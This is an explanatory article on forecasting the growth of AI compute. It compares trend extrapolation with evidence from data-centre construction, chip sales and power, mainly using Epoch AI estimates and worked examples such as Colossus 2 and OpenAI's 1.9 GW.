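# Adjusting trend forecasts of AI compute for known hardware and data-centre construction

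## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of evidence

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. It comes mostly from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which companies install by the hundred thousand in large data centres. Models have generally improved as developers trained them with more compute, so people who want to predict what AI systems will be able to do in two years, or how much electricity they will need, often start by forecasting compute. Most such forecasts extend a past growth rate. But large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, so chip orders, power contracts and building sites already show part of what will be running one to three years from now. A forecaster can use that evidence to correct the trend.

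Forecasters can estimate the future computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre from the past trend or from known construction. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, fitted a growth curve to the sites that had held the record since August 2024. Extending that curve to 1 July 2027 gives the equivalent of 2.9 million Nvidia H100 chips. In the same analysis, Epoch AI projected the capacity of the actual building sites it knew of. The largest in July 2027 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Two months later Epoch AI's page on the site, *Colossus 2*, listed a projection of 1.8 million for early 2027. News about a single site had narrowed the gap between the two methods from a factor of 2.6 to 1.6. Both projections use Epoch AI's data, so the gap doesn't come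 from two organisations counting chips differently.

### Four quantities that people call compute

The July 2027 question is about one site. Much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between that and three other quantities.

The compute used in a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it took to produce the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable ones of their time) has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest known run in Epoch's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

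The compute available to a developer is the capacity of the chips it can use at a given moment, whether or not it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, while Google DeepMind uses chips owned by its parent company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a figure for DeepMind that excludes chips Google rents to others, including Anthropic. Only part of a developer's compute goes into the training run behind a named model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that this run is only the last step, after experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and the training of unreleased models. Serving users takes a further share. Spending gives a rough idea of how fast available compute is growing, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4x for Anthropic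 and 3x for OpenAI.

The world's installed stock is the total capacity of all AI chips, equivalent to around 20 million H100s by May 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. This rate doesn't apply to the stock, which is the running total of those additions and would keep growing even if sales stayed flat. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, leaving aside chips that owners retire.

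A site's capacity is the combined computing capacity of a group of neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as neighbouring if they are less than 10 km apart. The record site is the data centre with the most computing capacity at a given date, and the fitted curve for record sites grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. A record site does not necessarily host a record training run, because its operator can divide the capacity among several users or jobs. Developers could also link several campuses for one run, though this is still uncommon.

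Simple accounting connects the four, and also explains why they can grow at different rates. For a training run:

FLOP in the run = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

A fivefold increase in the size of training runs does not require five times as many chips. A developer can train for longer, get closer to the chips' peak speed, move chips over from serving users, or rent a larger share of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than everyone else for a while. But if their share is 25%, doubling it twice would take up the whole world's supply.

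Record sites have more slack. The leader at the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100s' worth of chips, under 4% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025. If record sites kept growing 3.3 times a year and the stock 2.5 times, that share would rise by about a third each year, and more than a decade would pass before the arithmetic became impossible. (Other limits would presumably bind long before then.)

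### Units and growth arithmetic

FLOP measures the amount of computation done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed at which it is done. Because chips differ so much in speed, forecasters usually state capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets one H100e at 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to perform the 5×10²⁶ operations of the Grok 4 training run. Real runs take longer because they reach only a fraction of peak speed.

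Peak 8-bit speed is a reasonable measure for training but a worse one for serving users, which depends heavily on memory and networking. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year when compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A forecast in H100e can be right about the hardware and still miss most of that extra growth.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers in a data centre, excluding cooling and other overheads. Total facility power is 20–50% higher. A "one-gigawatt" site may therefore have a gigawatt for its computers or only about 0.7, depending on which figure the company is using. The amount of compute per watt also varies between sites. In late 2026 Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and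 OpenAI uses, at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. Abilene has a quarter more compute despite having a fifth less power because its chips do more per watt.

People quote growth either as a factor per year, *g*, or as a doubling time. The conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

With *g* = 3.3, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or 7 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every 10 months, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 suggests that compute per watt at the record sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, although the two fits do not cover exactly the same period. The projected level is today's value multiplied by *g* raised to the number of years ahead. The fitted curve stood at 0.81 million H100e on 8 June 2026, so 1.06 years later it reaches 0.81 × 3.3^1.06, which is the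 2.9 million for July 2027.

These quantities all measure physical hardware. Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find better training methods, model designs and data, which reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer has twice as many chips as in the base year and needs a third of the compute for the same result, it has six times the effective compute.

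### How capacity comes into being

Capacity exists only once two long sequences of work have met, one that produces chips and one that produces a place to run them.

A foundry first makes the chips' logic circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins each logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from other manufacturers, and a server maker builds the packages into racks. The chip vendor records the sale when it delivers to its immediate customer. Epoch AI notes that this customer can be the server assembler, in which case the sale is recorded before the eventual owner receives the chips. The deployment lag is the time between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre, which Epoch AI assumes is one quarter.

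The builder of a data centre acquires land, applies for permits, arranges a grid connection, puts up the buildings and brings in power. Builders in a hurry often try to bypass the grid connection, as xAI did for Colossus 2 by installing natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. The lead time is the time from the decision to build or order something to its operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The full lead time is longer because planning and permits come before construction.

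Then technicians install the chips, usually one building at a time, and the owner decides how to use them. The large technology companies rent some capacity to AI developers and other customers, give some to their own laboratories, and use some for products such as search and advertising recommendations. Epoch AI calls the ranking of these uses "quite unclear". If a Google or Meta site adds a million H100e, therefore, only part of that capacity goes to training frontier models.

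A project passes through five stages on the way, and the evidence for each is different:

1. Announced. A company has made a plan public, and there may be nothing on the ground. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that 51% of the giant projects proposed in 2021–2024 will either never go up or shrink.
2. Permitted. Local authorities have approved the plan. Air-quality permits are useful here, because they list backup generators and gas turbines with their capacities, and so hint at the power the builder has in mind.
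3. Under construction. Satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then cooling equipment. Epoch AI includes a planned site in its data only from this stage on, and only if it sees a significant chance of completion.
4. Powered. The site has electricity, from the grid or from its own turbines, and working cooling. It may still be waiting for chips.
5. Operating. The chips are in place and running.

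The pipeline is data-centre capacity that has been announced, permitted or started but is not yet operating. Large sites open in phases, so one site can be both in the pipeline and in operation. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was already running about 450,000 H100e in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also lists it as the largest planned site, with 2,263 MW of IT power due in the second quarter of 2028. Counting the whole site as either open or planned would therefore produce a large error.

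### The past series and build-out information

The baseline is the forecast that comes from extending the past trend alone. For record sites, that trend rests on only ten observations between August 2024 and May 2026, each a date and a capacity. Build-out information is evidence about particular planned chips, power supplies or facilities that the series does not contain, such as a turbine permit, a half-finished building or a chip order. In August 2026, for example, Colossus 2 was running 1.1 million H100e, which counted as past data, and Epoch AI expected another 700,000 there by early 2027, which was build-out information. Expected capacity becomes past data as it switches on. By late 2026 Epoch AI put the site at 1,475,000 H100e, so about half of the expected addition was already running.

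These two kinds of evidence overlap. Every past record site was once a plan, so the trend already reflects the usual volume of plans and the usual delays. A forecaster therefore learns very little from hearing that companies are building enormous data centres. The size and date of specific projects are useful when they would put the record above or below the trend.

Build-out information also mostly ends two to three years ahead, because Epoch AI waits for construction to begin before listing a site. Beyond that, the trend is nearly the only evidence. Build-out information is also more useful for some of the four quantities than for others. It is most useful for the record site, because the biggest sites are the hardest to miss, though Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and says it may have overlooked one abroad. It is much less useful for the world's stock, for which chip sales are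 a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered 46% of global AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. For one developer, the relevant evidence is mostly rental contracts, whose terms are often secret. A building site is weak evidence about any single training run.

Plans also change after a forecaster has used them, which past records mostly don't. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI's changelog, *AI data centers updates*, cut the projected capacity of QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100e to 2.25 million. In June, Epoch AI had expected that site to help bring the record back up to the trend in late 2027.

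## How a trend forecast is made, and what it assumes

Most baselines for AI compute come from log-linear regression. A forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each past value, plots it against the date and finds the straight line that runs closest to the points. Something that grows by the same factor every year makes a straight line in logarithms, so the method suits growth that compounds. In symbols:

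ln *C* = *a* + *b* × *t* + error

*C* is capacity, *t* is the number of years since the series began, *a* is the logarithm of the curve's starting value and *b* is the slope. The annual growth factor *g* equals e raised to the power *b*. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Because the errors are measured in logarithms, being off by a factor of two counts the same for a small site as for a large one.

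### The curve for record sites

Epoch AI fitted its curve for record sites this way. It counts ten past observations, though its published table lists only nine. Those nine are enough to reproduce the curve, whose values stand in the last column:

| Date of record | Site | Capacity (thousand H100e) | Fitted curve (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 80 | 93 |
| 2 Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100 | 100 |
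| 17 Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200 | 173 |
| 23 Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | 300 | 260 |
| 14 Oct 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370 | 375 |
| 23 Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 470 | 471 |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490 | 584 |
| 23 Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 690 | 631 |
| 28 May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760 | 782 |

Least squares gives *a* = 11.44, which is the logarithm of 93,000, and *b* = 1.185, so *g* = e^1.185 = 3.3. 1 July 2027 is 2.89 years after the first record, so the forecast is e^(11.44 + 1.185 × 2.89), or 2.9 million H100e, the same as before.

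The curve fits the records closely. Its largest error is at the February 2026 record, which it overestimates by 19%. But the regression uses only the days on which somebody set a record, and between those days the record stays flat while the curve keeps rising. Just before Colossus 1 doubled in February 2025, for instance, the record was still 100,000 and the curve had reached 170,000. Averaged over the whole period, the curve was about 14% above the standing record. This bias is small compared with the other uncertainties here, but it always raises the forecast.

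### What the intervals cover

Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around the curve. If the model is right, nine in ten new records should fall inside it. The bounds come from multiplying and dividing the forecast by this factor:

exp( *q* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/*S*) )

Here *s* is the typical size of the errors (0.122 for these data), *n* is the number of observations, *d* is the number of years between the forecast date and the average date of the observations, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the observation dates from that average. The multiplier *q* is 1.895, the value from Student's t-distribution that gives 90% coverage with nine points. Inside the root, the 1 allows for the scatter of the new record, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line, and *d*²/*S* for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows as the forecast extends further ahead.

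For July 2027, the root is √(1 + 0.11 + 0.99) and the factor is 1.4. The interval therefore runs from 2.0 to 4.0 million H100e, and its upper end matches Epoch AI's published bound. By April 2028, nearly two years after the last observation, the factor rises only to 1.5.

That looks too narrow, because the formula wrongly treats the errors as independent. Five sites supply all nine records, and New Carlisle supplies three of them. Epoch AI estimates most sites' capacity from their power supply and the efficiency of the chips their owners usually buy, so a mistake about New Carlisle's chips would shift all three of its records together.

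The same data give a confidence interval of 2.9 to 3.7 times a year for the growth rate. This interval covers only the uncertainty in the average slope, so quoting it as the uncertainty of a forecast leaves out the scatter of individual records around the trend.

Epoch AI ran a simulation to see how much errors in its data could affect the trend. It expects its capacity estimate for a record site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its date to be within three months. For other sites, which it has researched less, it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. It randomly altered the data by amounts of this kind, picked out the record sites again and refitted the line, repeating the process 1,000 times. The growth rate was 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1 at the 95th. Applied to the curve's June 2026 level, those rates give a range of 2.0 to 4.6 million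 H100e for July 2027. After two years, the range would be 4 to 21 million.

Epoch AI calls this range illustrative. The simulated records are too high on average, because a site is more likely to count as a record when random error inflates its capacity. To avoid this bias, Epoch AI kept the same six record events in all 10,000 runs when it carried out a similar exercise for the power capacity of record sites in September 2026. The simulated growth in power ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year around an estimate of 2.3, compared with a formal confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. This range is also biased, because random errors in the dates spread the points out in time and make the trend line flatter. Neither simulation gives a proper probability range, but both suggest that the formal confidence intervals are too narrow.

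These calculations describe the uncertainty about a trend line, assuming the line continues. None of them allows for a trend break, meaning a lasting change in growth rate or level that the past values did not show.

### The choice of window

The forecaster also has to decide where the series begins, and no interval accounts for that choice. Epoch AI starts with the launch of Colossus 1, on the grounds that this is when the investment boom began to deliver finished data centres. This is reasonable, but without the two records of August and September 2024, the same regression gives growth of 2.8 times a year, and the forecast for July 2027 falls from 2.9 to 2.2 million H100e. Those two points strongly affect the slope because they are much earlier than the others.

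A longer window gives a lower rate again. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. This series is only roughly comparable, since it covers individual systems rather than whole campuses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth equally to the number of chips and the performance of each chip, which both rose 1.6 times a year. The paper estimates that its data cover only 10–20% of existing capacity.

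Estimates for the whole world show the effect of the window more clearly. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its October estimate, the 2.5 times a year mentioned earlier, starts in 2024 and so leaves out the sixfold growth of 2023. Both are estimates of additions to capacity, explicitly in October's case, and the main difference between them is the starting date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed the January estimate under the title "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months", which sounds like the installed stock, but the regression used the H100e sold in each quarter.

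The slowdown was already visible in the data behind the January estimate. Nvidia and Google are the only chip designers whose sales those data cover before 2024. Their combined sales rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later and 1.52 million a year after that, which gives growth factors of 5.9 and 2.8. (The 2022 figure omits a month of Google's chips, so the first factor is slightly too high.) A single straight line through these data averages one exceptional year with two that were more ordinary. The exceptional year followed the release of ChatGPT, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume, and a forecaster who uses the growth factor of 3.3 is implicitly expecting a partial repeat of it. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies capacity by 36, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 16.

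The forecast also depends on where the series ends. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Six days after this estimate came out, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100e.

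### Stock and additions

In any year, the stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of that year's additions to the stock at the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the start of 2025 was one unit, additions that year were two units and the stock ended at three. If additions then grow 2.5 times a year, they reach five units in 2026, which brings the stock to eight, or 2.7 times its size a year earlier. In 2027 additions reach 12.5 units and the stock reaches 20.5, which is growth of 2.6 times. The stock's growth rate therefore falls towards that of additions, even though additions keep growing at the same rate.

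That fits the 2.6-fold annual growth in compute capacity mentioned earlier. The figure measures growth in the stock, because it compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Confusing the stock with additions to it causes little error at present, because the two happen to be growing at nearly the same rate.

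Relying on the stock alone would badly mislead a forecaster in a slump. If additions had stayed at two units in 2026, the stock would still have risen from three units to five, or by 67%. The forecaster would see slower growth in the stock, but not that sales had stopped growing. Quarterly additions reveal a trend break sooner, though they are noisier because product launches make them fluctuate. Both series count all chips sold, including those that are waiting for a building or that their owners have retired.

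### A total made of several trends

The size of a training run is the product of several factors, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* repeats Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Multiplied together, these give annual growth of 3.6 times, less than the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI finds since 2020. The periods differ, and the three factors leave out changes in how fully developers use their chips. In logarithms, where the contributions add up, longer runs account for about a third of the 3.6-fold growth.

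Longer runs are also the contribution with the most obvious limit. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models that were among the five largest of their time and found that training time has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but it must then buy older chips and begin with older methods. If *L* is the length of the run in years and *r* is the rate at which chips and methods improve, the effective compute at the finish is proportional to:

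*L* × e^(−*rL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best training length is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. A developer that trains for longer would have done better to start later.

Allowing for uncertainty in its inputs, Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, training runs will reach that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft because it assumes that developers can't take full advantage of improvements that arrive during a run, and Epoch AI thinks they can add newly bought chips part-way through.

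Suppose training runs reach the length limit in 2027 and stop getting longer. A chart of training compute up to then would show no sign of the coming slowdown, because run length would have been growing steadily. If everything else continued as before, total growth would fall from 5 times a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times. After one year the largest run would be a factor of 1.4 below the old trend, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between models. After three years it would be a factor of 2.7 below.

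Developers might also make up the difference with more chips, but the number of chips per run would then have to grow about 2.4 times a year instead of 1.7. The total would still look smooth, although one of its causes had ended and another had sped up. Demand for chips, buildings and electricity would rise faster than before. A forecaster who breaks the total into parts can at least ask whether anyone is building enough to meet that demand.

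### Two early forecasts

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth by a factor of 11.5 a year.

Four years later CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argued that this growth "cannot be sustained for long" and might already be slowing. It gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. CSET thought developers would almost certainly be unable to overcome all three well enough to sustain the past decade's growth rate. It therefore advised policymakers to prioritise attracting and training researchers over outspending rivals on computing power.

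CSET was right about the 3.4-month doubling, since its own figures show that growth had already fallen behind that pace. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that first popularised deep learning, which means compute grew between 5 and 6 times a year on average. At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, the increase over those years would have been more than 100 million times.

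But growth then continued at close to that slower rate. Epoch AI puts it at fivefold a year since 2020. So whether CSET's prediction came true depends on which of the two rates is used for the past decade. The obstacles CSET listed were real, and companies responded to the first mostly by spending far more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

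A forecaster who had applied OpenAI's doubling time from 2020 onwards would have overestimated compute by a factor of about 65 after five years. One who had expected growth to stall because of the cost would have underestimated it. Forecasters could know that a growth rate must eventually end without knowing when, or what rate would follow.

### The assumption under test

Extending a fitted line assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue at the same proportional pace. Those causes include larger budgets, faster chips, quicker construction and the usual flow of announcements. The trend already reflects that flow of announcements, and the baseline holds only if that flow keeps growing too.

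Keeping the same proportional pace is demanding because each year's gain must be larger than the last. Between late May 2025 and late May 2026, the record rose from 200,000 to 760,000 H100e, a gain of 560,000. To reach 3.3 times its May 2026 level by May 2027, it would have to gain about 1.75 million, about three times the previous year's gain.

In the same series, a new record has come every 12 weeks on average since August 2024, and each has been about a third larger than the last. A newly announced site that fits this usual pattern is no reason to adjust the trend forecast, but a long gap between records is. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of planned sites had such a gap, with no new record between July 2026 and October 2027.

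## Turning plans for sites, power and chips into dated compute

Companies usually announce a planned data centre's power, in megawatts or gigawatts, and seldom its computing capacity. Most capacities in Epoch AI's June 2026 list are therefore converted from power. The long gap between records in that list is only as reliable as those conversions and their dates.

### From power to computing capacity

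Facility power includes cooling and other overheads, which the forecaster has to remove first:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

A site's peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is its total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Companies tend to publish lower figures (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but those are annual averages, and a data centre needs the most cooling on the hottest days. The main source of error is not knowing which kind of power a company has announced. Dividing by 1.4 when the number was already IT power makes the result almost 30% too low. Treating a site's average electricity consumption as its capacity causes a similar error, because average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch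 AI.

IT power then gives the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

Server power per chip is the chip's share of the power used by everything in its server, including ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI uses 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. The factor of 1.14 allows for the other IT equipment in the building and brings the totals to about 1,450 and 2,090 watts. Dividing a data centre's power by the rated power of the chip alone would give far too many chips, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

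The main source of error here is the type of chip, which companies often don't disclose. Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, Epoch assumes a mix of two generations of TPU.

The next step converts chips to H100e:

H100e = chips × peak 8-bit speed per chip ÷ 1.979×10¹⁵

A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. The inputs to this conversion are easy to misread by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the calculations, and these are double the speeds that apply to most work. The unit counted also varies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI explains that he was counting each GPU's two pieces of silicon separately, so there were 3 million GPUs.

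With capacity in H100e, the formula for the compute in a training run becomes:

FLOP = H100e × 1.979×10¹⁵ × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) is the main source of error in this step, and it can't be inferred from satellite images or power contracts. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100e running for 100 days would perform about 6×10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Grok 4's training run took. The total would be 4.3×10²⁶ at 25% and 8.6×10²⁶ at 50%.

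### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

In 2025 OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it used: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that these figures mean IT power, partly because the industry quotes that more often. If so, the first step drops out, and the answer depends mostly on the chips. OpenAI mainly used two generations of Nvidia chip, Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell. A megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e of Hopper chips or 1,210 H100e of GB200s, so 1.9 GW gives:

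| Blackwell's share of the power | Computing capacity (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 |
| 25% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.80 |
| 75% | 2.05 |
| 100% | 2.30 |

Every row has the same power, but the last has 76% more compute than the first. To choose a row, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold over the same period, allowing for a deployment lag. This gives about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, and each generation draws about half the power. Epoch's full model also includes OpenAI's older A100 chips and allows for errors in the power figure. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

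The lag matters even though OpenAI reported its capacity directly. Blackwell chips only began to sell in quantity around the start of 2025, so a longer lag means fewer of them were running by December. Uncertainty about the lag alone can put the result anywhere from 17% below to 16% above the central estimate. If the 1.9 GW was facility power, the result falls to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI finds that "surprisingly low" and treats it as a further reason to prefer the other reading. This is sensible, but it means the estimate depends partly on what Epoch AI already expected the answer to be.

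As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending was rising, so the 2025 total understates the rate at the end of the year, which was about $24 billion a year if the rise was smooth. Dividing that rate by the price of renting a chip for a year gives the number of chips OpenAI was renting. Epoch AI's median from this method is 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

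The two methods agree to within 6% for the end of 2025, which is encouraging because they share few inputs. They agree much less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 according to the power method and 3.2 according to the spending method. A forecaster can be fairly confident about OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but much less confident about how fast it grew that year.

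The owner of a site that won't open for two years may not have bought its chips yet, so a forecast of the site's compute can depend more on the assumed chips than on the power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. Power grows by a factor of 1.7 and compute by 4.5. In logarithms, about a third of the projected growth comes from power, which cooling equipment and permits can help confirm. The rest comes from the expectation that Google will be running much more efficient chips.

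### How Epoch AI observes sites

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and sometimes by accident. Its researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus nearby. They recognise an AI data centre from above by its rows of cooling units, its backup generators and its electrical substation.

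Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show equipment, but they are frequent enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. For cooling equipment, the researchers buy images with a resolution of 30 cm or better, on which they can count the fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw:

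IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. One building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW.

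Results are not always that close. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's answers were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so they are a generous test. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can produce much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW for a single building, which was clearly impossible. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

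Permits and company statements help check the images, and are often the only evidence about buildings not yet under construction. The combined capacity of the backup generators on an air-quality permit often matches a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install fewer generators, so adding them up would underestimate the sites that matter most for the record. It helps to have several kinds of evidence. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

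Epoch AI judges its own estimates for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 in capacity and three months in date 80% of the time. The date error matters as much as the capacity error, because when the record grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, three months is equivalent to a factor of 1.35 in capacity. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.5. Projections of unfinished sites are even less certain, and are more likely to be too early than too late.

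Outside checks are scarce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also tracks sites by satellite, but it sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle site as the first to reach 1 GW of IT power, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Without access to SemiAnalysis's workings, a forecaster can't tell which tracker was wrong, or about what.

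Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. The June 2026 analysis put coverage at 26% (5.2 million H100e operating at known sites in March, compared with 20.2 million sold through 2025). By September, Epoch AI reported 44% coverage across 86 sites.

The combined capacity of all known sites is a poor measure of growth because it also rises when coverage improves. If coverage rises from 26% to 44%, the combined capacity increases by a factor of 1.7 even if nobody builds anything. Forecasters also can't estimate the world's capacity by dividing the total at known sites by the coverage. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing its sites with chip sales, so the division just returns the figure for chip sales. Changes in coverage affect the record site less because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first.

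### From chip sales to operating chips

Sales figures include the chips in sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, then divides each model's share by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold. It uses a similar method for Google's TPUs, based on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

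Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the method. Huang's figures for sales outside China through October 2025 were 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total number of chips is 2% too low, but its computing capacity is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. Estimates for other companies are less certain. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new assumptions about which TPUs Google had been buying raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their computing capacity by 36%. Most of Epoch's intervals for chip sales extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

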